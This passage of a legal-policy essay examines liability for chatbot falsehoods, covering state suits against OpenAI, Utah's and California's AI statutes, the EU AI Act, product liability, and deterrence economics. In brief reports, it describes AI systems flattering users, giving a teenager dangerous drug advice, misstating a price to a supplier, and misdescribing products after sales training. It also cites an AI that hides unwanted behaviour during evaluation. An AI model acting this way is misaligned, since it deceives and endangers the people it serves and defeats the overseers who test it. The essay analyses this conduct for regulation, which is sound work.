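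Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act forbids misrepresentation whether or not anyone was misled, but it forbids omitting a material fact only if the business intended others to rely on the omission. On its omission count, Arizona must therefore show that OpenAI had this intent, even to get an injunction. It could argue that OpenAI knew its model flattered people and wanted them to keep trusting it. That is easier to argue for the period after OpenAI publicly described the problem in 2025.

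The count about professional advice comes closest to treating a chatbot's false answers as unlawful in themselves. Under the unfairness test, Arizona would not need to find an advertisement that promised good advice. Several of the suits cite the case of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. An answer like that can cause substantial injury, and a teenager who does not know the risk is poorly placed to notice the error. It is less certain whether the harm outweighs the benefits, because ChatGPT also gives correct advice to people who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. Arizona would do well to give the court error rates for the kinds of questions people actually ask.

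The other states' laws differ in how they treat unintended falsehoods. Iowa's attorney general can generally obtain an injunction or refunds without proving that the company knew a claim was false, but this exemption does not cover omissions. Kansas law covers the omission of a material fact only if it was wilful. Idaho makes liability for every practice on its list of deceptive practices depend on what the business knew or should have known, a test that Florida applies only to penalties. Calling American consumer law effect-based is therefore fairly accurate for false statements but rather less so for omissions, which are a large part of what these states allege.

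California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorneys general usually bring consumer cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, a quarter of Florida's maximum. The law does not require a wilful breach, so California could seek penalties for deception that OpenAI had no reason to foresee. In every state, the total penalty also depends on how the court counts violations.

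### OpenAI's response and the Meta precedent

In response to the eight suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, mentioned parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and models adapted to younger users. The company had also introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

*Platformer*'s report, republished as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), predicts that OpenAI will repeat arguments Meta made about its social networks, including free speech, the new protections, and the claim that people who were harmed were in crisis before they used the product. The last argument could matter a great deal to the fraud and negligence counts, which require proof that OpenAI caused the harm. It is much weaker against a claim that OpenAI's statements were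 likely to mislead, because the state can win that claim without showing that anyone was hurt.

The comparison with Meta favors the states. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, according to the state, it knew they were not. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The new suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

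The New Mexico case is a good precedent for the advertising claims, which also compare what a company told the public with what it knew. It offers little guidance on whether a chatbot's flattery or its use of "I" can be deceptive. If the states have OpenAI documents that contradict its public claims about safety, they may find it simpler to rely on those, and the courts would then not need to decide the newer questions.

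At the announcement of the eight suits, Bird quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark shows that Altman knew ChatGPT could do harm, but not that he knew a particular safety claim was false. OpenAI's admission that no system is perfect is also too general to be a strong defence, because a parent who read that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe "by default" might reasonably have expected more protection than that admission implies.

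## Laws and proposals that judge effects instead of intent

The states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer statutes that predate ChatGPT. Utah, California and the European Union have since passed laws specifically about AI. Utah and California barred companies from defending themselves by blaming the AI, while the EU banned deceptive AI where serious harm is likely. None of these laws makes a company liable simply because its chatbot told a customer something false.

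### Utah's rule against blaming the AI

In February 2024 a Utah Senate committee voted unanimously for an AI bill. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Who's to blame if a chatbot tells a lie?* (2024) reported that the bill would blame the business behind the chatbot. The text that passed, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, is narrower. If a company breaks one of the state's consumer protection statutes, it is "not a defense" that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

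Someone still has to prove the violation, which was often difficult in the law's first year. Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act lists more than twenty deceptive practices, and at that time a business committed one only if it acted "knowingly or intentionally". An airline whose chatbot invented a refund policy could not have blamed the chatbot, but it could have argued that nobody at the airline knew about the answer, and that would have been a good defense.

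The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) removed those words, effective May 2025. The current list, in the legislature's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2025), includes false statements about a customer's "rights, remedies, or obligations", which describes the refund sentence well. The legislature kept the phrase "with intent to deceive" for some false claims about charities, so it presumably meant to drop intent elsewhere. Finn Law Group's *Utah Strengthens Consumer Protection Laws* quotes Katie Hass, who directs the state's Division of Consumer Protection, as saying it "doesn’t really matter if you knew or should have known". That is stricter than Florida's rule on civil penalties, which lets a company avoid a penalty if its ignorance was reasonable. Florida, Arizona and Iowa can all obtain an injunction against a false statement without proving intent, which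 casts doubt on the law firm's view that most states still require such proof.

The same amendment made private lawsuits less attractive. A consumer who proved a loss used to recover at least $2,000, but now recovers only the actual loss and costs. Class actions for damages remain limited to practices that a rule, judgment or settlement had already condemned, and a new kind of chatbot error would probably not qualify. Redress therefore depends largely on the regulator or on luck. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* reports that Robert Brown, whose home warranty company's chatbot promised him $3,000, received a cheque after a television reporter contacted the company. The regulator might have had trouble pursuing his case, because the Sales Practices Act does not cover insurance and a home warranty resembles it.

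Utah has moved the rule around its code since 2024 without changing its substance. The Utah Legislature re-enacted it in 2025 through *S.B. 226*, and *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026) added the AI chapter to the laws that the consumer division enforces. The current chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if the customer clearly asks, which Brown did not know to do. A business that labels its chatbot as AI throughout the conversation cannot breach this disclosure duty, but the label does not excuse false answers.

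### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains that Krell wrote the bill in response to cases in which AI had drawn children into self-harm or suicide. The rule covers more than Utah's because it applies in any civil lawsuit, including one for negligence or fraud.

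The bill does not create a new claim, however. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it alongside the state's existing negligence law, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The claimant must still prove that lack of care. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators clarified in September 2025 which defences would remain available. The final text preserves every defence except blaming the model. Defendants can still present evidence about "causation or foreseeability" and about how much of the fault belongs to someone else, so a deployer and a developer can still blame each other.

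The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. An airline cannot argue that its chatbot invented a refund policy by itself, but it can still argue that no reasonable airline would have foreseen the invention. Many defendants will presumably recast the barred argument as one about foreseeability. The prohibition should matter most for agents that work for days without supervision, because a defendant might otherwise claim that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's deliberate act sometimes does.

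AB 316 does little to help a claim in deceit. A supplier who lowered its price because of a false quote has to prove that someone at the company knew the quote was false. If the company answers that nobody knew, AB 316 probably does not bar that defense, because the company is disputing part of the supplier's case instead of blaming the AI. The supplier must still rely on the uncertain rules for attributing knowledge to a company.

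### The EU's ban on deceptive AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system that relies on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

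The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025, not binding on courts) apply the word "purposefully", which seems to require intent, only to manipulation and treat deceptive techniques as a separate category. The Commission defines these techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. It includes systems that deceive "without any human intending them to do so", for example because deception improved their performance in training. El and Zou's models behaved this way on a small scale, misdescribing products more often after training on sales.

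Ordinary hallucinations may fall outside the ban, according to the Commission, if the system presents false information only incidentally, the provider has explained the system's limits and added safeguards, and nobody is using the system in a sensitive area such as health or education. Permanent warnings like those that Italy's competition authority obtained would help a provider meet these conditions.

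For most customers, the main obstacle is the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the Commission uses as a guide to what counts as distortion under the Act, requires only a likely effect on an average consumer's decision. Under that directive, the Hungarian subscriber in the UPC case won a dispute over a few days of cable television. A recital to the AI Act mentions important effects on financial interests, so losing one's savings could qualify as significant harm, but losing the difference between two fares almost certainly would not. A regulator could try to add up small losses, since article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group of persons. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

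In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. The chatbot would break the ban even if its provider never wanted this. But the Commission also says that the provider had failed to take suitable preventive measures, which suggests that a careful provider would have a defence. On this reading, the ban resembles negligence law more than its wording implies.

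The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left article 5(1)(a) unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains. A provider breaks them if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system for that purpose. A similar test for deception would cover a chatbot that gives every passenger the same false policy, but probably not a single invented answer, because nobody could reproduce it reliably.

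### Why the Product Liability Directive leaves out lost money

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to holding companies liable without fault. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. National rules under it apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

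The directive covers only listed kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the product itself; and loss of data not used for work. Financial loss counts if it follows from one of these, so someone hospitalised by bad medical advice could claim lost wages. A recital expressly excludes financial loss that does not result from any injury or damage, such as the amount Moffatt overpaid for tickets or the $3,000 that Brown expected.

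Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a wrong answer about a fare is not dangerous. Financial losses can also spread much further than physical ones. A chatbot that misstated a company's profits could cost thousands of investors money, and an insurer would struggle to price liability without fault for all their losses. The EU therefore left purely financial losses to contract law, consumer law and national rules on negligence. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make it easier to prove fault for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

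Even an injured user may have difficulty winning a claim if the chatbot only gave bad information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A chatbot is harder to separate from its answers, since producing them is all it does. But the new directive's recitals also state that information is not a product, and providers will surely rely on that.

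### The UK guidance on AI agents

Britain has no comparable AI statute, so the CMA explained in March 2026 how existing consumer law applies to AI agents. Businesses are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee. The CMA also expects them to tell customers about the AI if this might affect their decisions, and to have a person actively check what the agent does. In one example, an agent recommends the cheapest deals. The CMA says the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers, all of which Trivago had explained badly or not at all.

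RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. But its comparison of AI agents with employees could matter to customers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects that comparison in negligence, which may leave a passenger without a claim against a careful airline. Under consumer law, the airline's care does not affect whether it misled him.

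The airline's care may still affect whether the passenger receives any money. When Britain gave consumers their own right to damages for misleading practices in 2014, it exempted traders who could show that the practice resulted from a mistake or a cause beyond their control, and that they had taken all reasonable precautions. Under such an exemption, a regulator could order a careful airline to correct its chatbot while the passenger recovered no damages.

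| Law | What it changes | What a claimant or regulator must still prove | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI law | A company cannot blame generative AI | A breach of a consumer statute, usually without proof of knowledge since 2025 | Administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's AB 316 | A defendant cannot claim that the AI acted autonomously | Every element of an existing claim | Whatever that claim allows |
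| EU AI Act, article 5(1)(a) | Deceptive techniques are illegal where serious harm is likely | Deceptive technique, material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Software makers are liable without fault | Defect, causation, and damage on the directive's list | Compensation |

### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

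Several scholars want to go further than these laws. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on intent, so a company that replaces people with programs might escape liability for conduct that would have been wrongful in a person. They propose holding AI programs, and thereby the people who build and use them, to objective standards. A court could presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, as courts often presume about people. Alternatively, the law could drop intent and impose a duty of reasonable care or strict liability.

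Which of these a court chooses makes a large difference. In the vending experiment, Opus 5.5 misstated to a supplier what it was paying for soda. If a court presumed that the model intended to mislead, the company using it would have committed deceit and might owe punitive damages in many American states. Under a duty of care, the court would look instead at how the company had set up and supervised the agent.

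Ayres and Balkin mainly discuss defamation and copyright, where they favour requiring companies to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They compare a program that defames someone to a badly designed product. If courts applied the same standard to a chatbot's false statements about refunds, a passenger would recover nothing from an airline that had tested its chatbot properly. But Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should owe a lower duty because they used a program instead of a person. That principle would favour the passenger more, because the airline would be liable whenever it would have been liable for a clerk's giving the same answer.

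### Willis on testing what customers believe

Lauren Willis, an American law professor, would make companies responsible for producing the evidence. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), she argues that a company can make every required disclosure and still leave its customers confused, so regulators should require companies to show through testing that enough of their customers understand what they are buying. *Deception by Design* (2020) extends this argument to online marketing. A seller's software may test many versions of a page and keep the one that sells best, even if that version works by misleading people and no employee has noticed. Willis points out that companies already measure how customers respond to their marketing, and she would require them to use the same methods to show that they are not deceiving anyone.

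An airline could do this by asking a random group of customers who have used its chatbot what they think the refund policy is. This would reveal statements that are accurate but misleading, which an expert comparing the chatbot's text with the policy might miss.

A survey would be less useful for detecting answers that the chatbot rarely makes up. If the chatbot misleads 0.5% of customers, a survey of 1,000 would reach about five of them. Many more would have received the correct answer and forgotten it. The airline could survey a second group who had read the policy on its website, but with samples of this size, a difference of half a percentage point would be too small to distinguish from ordinary misunderstandings. Checking a random sample of the company's logs would find such errors more reliably. The two methods complement each other, since the log check measures what the chatbot told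 people and the survey measures what they came to believe.

### Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on a duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute are concerned about harm that no individual customer would sue over. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplify, or omit sources and doubts. One such answer rarely does much damage, but millions of them could gradually make a society's shared knowledge less reliable.

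The paper "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds that EU law imposes duties to tell the truth only in particular sectors or on particular speakers. It therefore proposes such a duty for providers of language models, and society would work out the details through open and democratic processes. The duty would apply even where nobody buys anything, so it would cover the false answer about a university campus that Liang received in Hangzhou, although he could prove no loss.

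The duty would also be hard to enforce because it is so broad. A regulator would need to measure how careless a model's answers were overall, and courts have little experience of judging that. The duty would do little for a passenger like Moffatt, because a model's provider cannot be expected to know every airline's refund terms, and consumer law already covers the airline that does know them.

### How the same rule can deter too little or too much

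A rule that ignores intent determines who is liable, but how much a company spends on preventing false answers depends on how much it expects to pay for them. Suppose an airline's chatbot holds a million conversations and misleads the customer in 0.5% of them, costing each of those customers $40. In this invented example, 5,000 people lose a total of $200,000.

Few people sue over $40. If 2% of those customers sued and won, the airline would pay 100 of them a total of $4,000. If a regulator obtained a penalty of $10,000 for every violation, which is Florida's maximum for wilful ones, the airline would pay $50 million, even though the chatbot and the customers' losses would be the same.

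| What the airline pays | Total | Compared with customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual losses of the 2% who sue | $4,000 | 2% |
| $2,000 to each of the same people | $200,000 | Equal |
| $2,500 for each violation | $12.5 million | 62.5 times |
| $10,000 for each violation | $50 million | 250 times |

Suppose a better checking system would cost $100,000 and prevent 4,000 of the 5,000 misleading answers. It would save customers $160,000, so it is worth installing. But an airline that expects to pay only the small claims would save $3,200, so it would not install the system. If the airline expected the full penalties instead, it would save $40 million and would be willing to spend many times more on precautions than the errors cost customers.

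Economists have a standard solution to the first problem. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that a company that pays for only some of the harm it causes should pay more each time it is held liable. If *h* is the loss and *p* is the chance of having to pay for it, each payment should be *h*/*p*. Here that is $40/0.02, or $2,000, which is coincidentally the minimum award that Utah abolished in 2025. Under the old rule, the 100 customers who sued would have received $200,000 in total, equal to the harm the airline had caused. However, a $2,000 award would also have tempted more people to sue.

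The same reasoning can justify high penalties if regulators rarely act. A 0.4% chance of paying $50 million also comes to $200,000 on average. But a company cannot easily know that its chance is 0.4%, and no airline that had to pay the $50 million would feel that the amount was right. Very large penalties also do not deter a company that could never pay them. Character Technologies owed more than it was likely to raise by selling its business, so an extra $50 million in penalties would have changed little for its owners.

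Judges can avoid the extremes if the statute gives them discretion. The Australian judge in *Trivago* ignored the theoretical maximum and imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million for about A$30 million in overpayments, roughly one and a half times the loss. At the same ratio, the airline in the example would face a penalty of about $300,000. That would justify the $100,000 checking system if the airline thought a penalty likely, but it would not make the airline abandon the chatbot.

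### Whether companies would stop answering

Critics of effect-based rules fear that companies would give fewer useful answers. Suppose the airline's chatbot saves a million customers a wait on the telephone, and the time saved is worth $2 to each of them. The chatbot provides $2 million in benefits and causes $200,000 in losses, so the public is better off with it. But an airline that expected to pay $50 million would switch it off, or make it answer every question about money with a telephone number.

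One reply is that this objection supports smaller penalties, not an intent requirement. An airline that had to pay only the $200,000 would keep its chatbot if the chatbot saved more than that in staff costs. For over a century, businesses have been held responsible for what their clerks tell customers, and this has not stopped them from running enquiry desks. Some answers, such as the login policy that Cursor's support bot invented, are also better withheld.

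The reply is convincing for an airline, which gets much of the benefit of its chatbot, but less convincing for the developer of a free, general-purpose chatbot. A student who uses it to understand a chemistry problem gets most of the benefit, but under strict liability the developer would bear the whole cost of any error. The developer would then have a reason to refuse questions that are worth answering. This is probably the best argument for judging the Hangzhou company more leniently than Air Canada.

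### Who would do the checking

Enforcing these laws takes staff and time. To obtain the *Trivago* penalty, the ACCC needed an expert, confidential data and, after winning on liability, more than two more years. No regulator could do as much for every chatbot that has given a false answer. A strict rule that nobody enforces may even help dishonest companies, because their careful competitors will spend money obeying it.

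Willis's proposal partly answers this, since companies would pay for the testing and the regulator would only review it. But a company wants to pass its own test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The European Commission's guidelines describe an AI system that similarly learns to suspend unwanted behaviour during an evaluation and resume it afterwards. Willis's method is harder to cheat than a test of the model alone, because it measures what real customers believe after ordinary conversations. It would be harder still if an independent tester chose the customers.

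Critics also object that regulators and courts should not decide what is accurate. This is a serious problem for a general duty of truth, because a court might have to rule on disputed questions of history or medicine. In the United States, such a duty would probably violate the First Amendment. Wachter and colleagues would leave the standard to democratic processes, which would make it more legitimate, but a majority can be wrong about a fact.

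The objection has little force where customers have lost money. Air Canada, for example, had stated in writing whether it accepted refund claims after travel. A rule limited to a company's own prices, terms and actions would keep officials out of most arguments about truth, but it would leave careless speech on other subjects largely unregulated.

### Careful and careless companies

If an airline's chatbot gives a false answer, the airline breaks an effect-based rule whether it tested the chatbot for months or released it untested. This can seem unfair, especially since the legal term for both airlines' conduct is "deceptive", a word most people associate with dishonesty.

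The careful airline would usually pay less because it makes fewer mistakes. If testing cut its error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, and it had to compensate everyone, it would owe $40,000 for a million conversations instead of $200,000. A judge wouldn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company that pays only when it is careless has no reason to care about the harm that remains after reasonable precautions, so it may engage in too much of a risky activity. A company that pays for all the harm would also consider whether its chatbot should answer questions about refunds at all.

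Legislators can also consider how careful a business was when they set the remedy. In Utah, a court setting a fine considers whether the business meant to deceive, what it did to prevent the violation and whether it reimbursed customers. A business that proves it made an honest error despite having reasonable procedures can limit what customers recover to the amount it unjustly gained. Under this limit, a passenger who paid the airline $40 too much could get it back, since the airline has the money, but one who spent $40 on a hotel because of the same false answer might get nothing.

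Moving the question of care to this later stage helps claimants in practice. In a negligence case, the customer has to show that the company was careless, usually without seeing its test results or logs. A company that wants a lower fine, or a limit on what it owes, has to produce those records itself.
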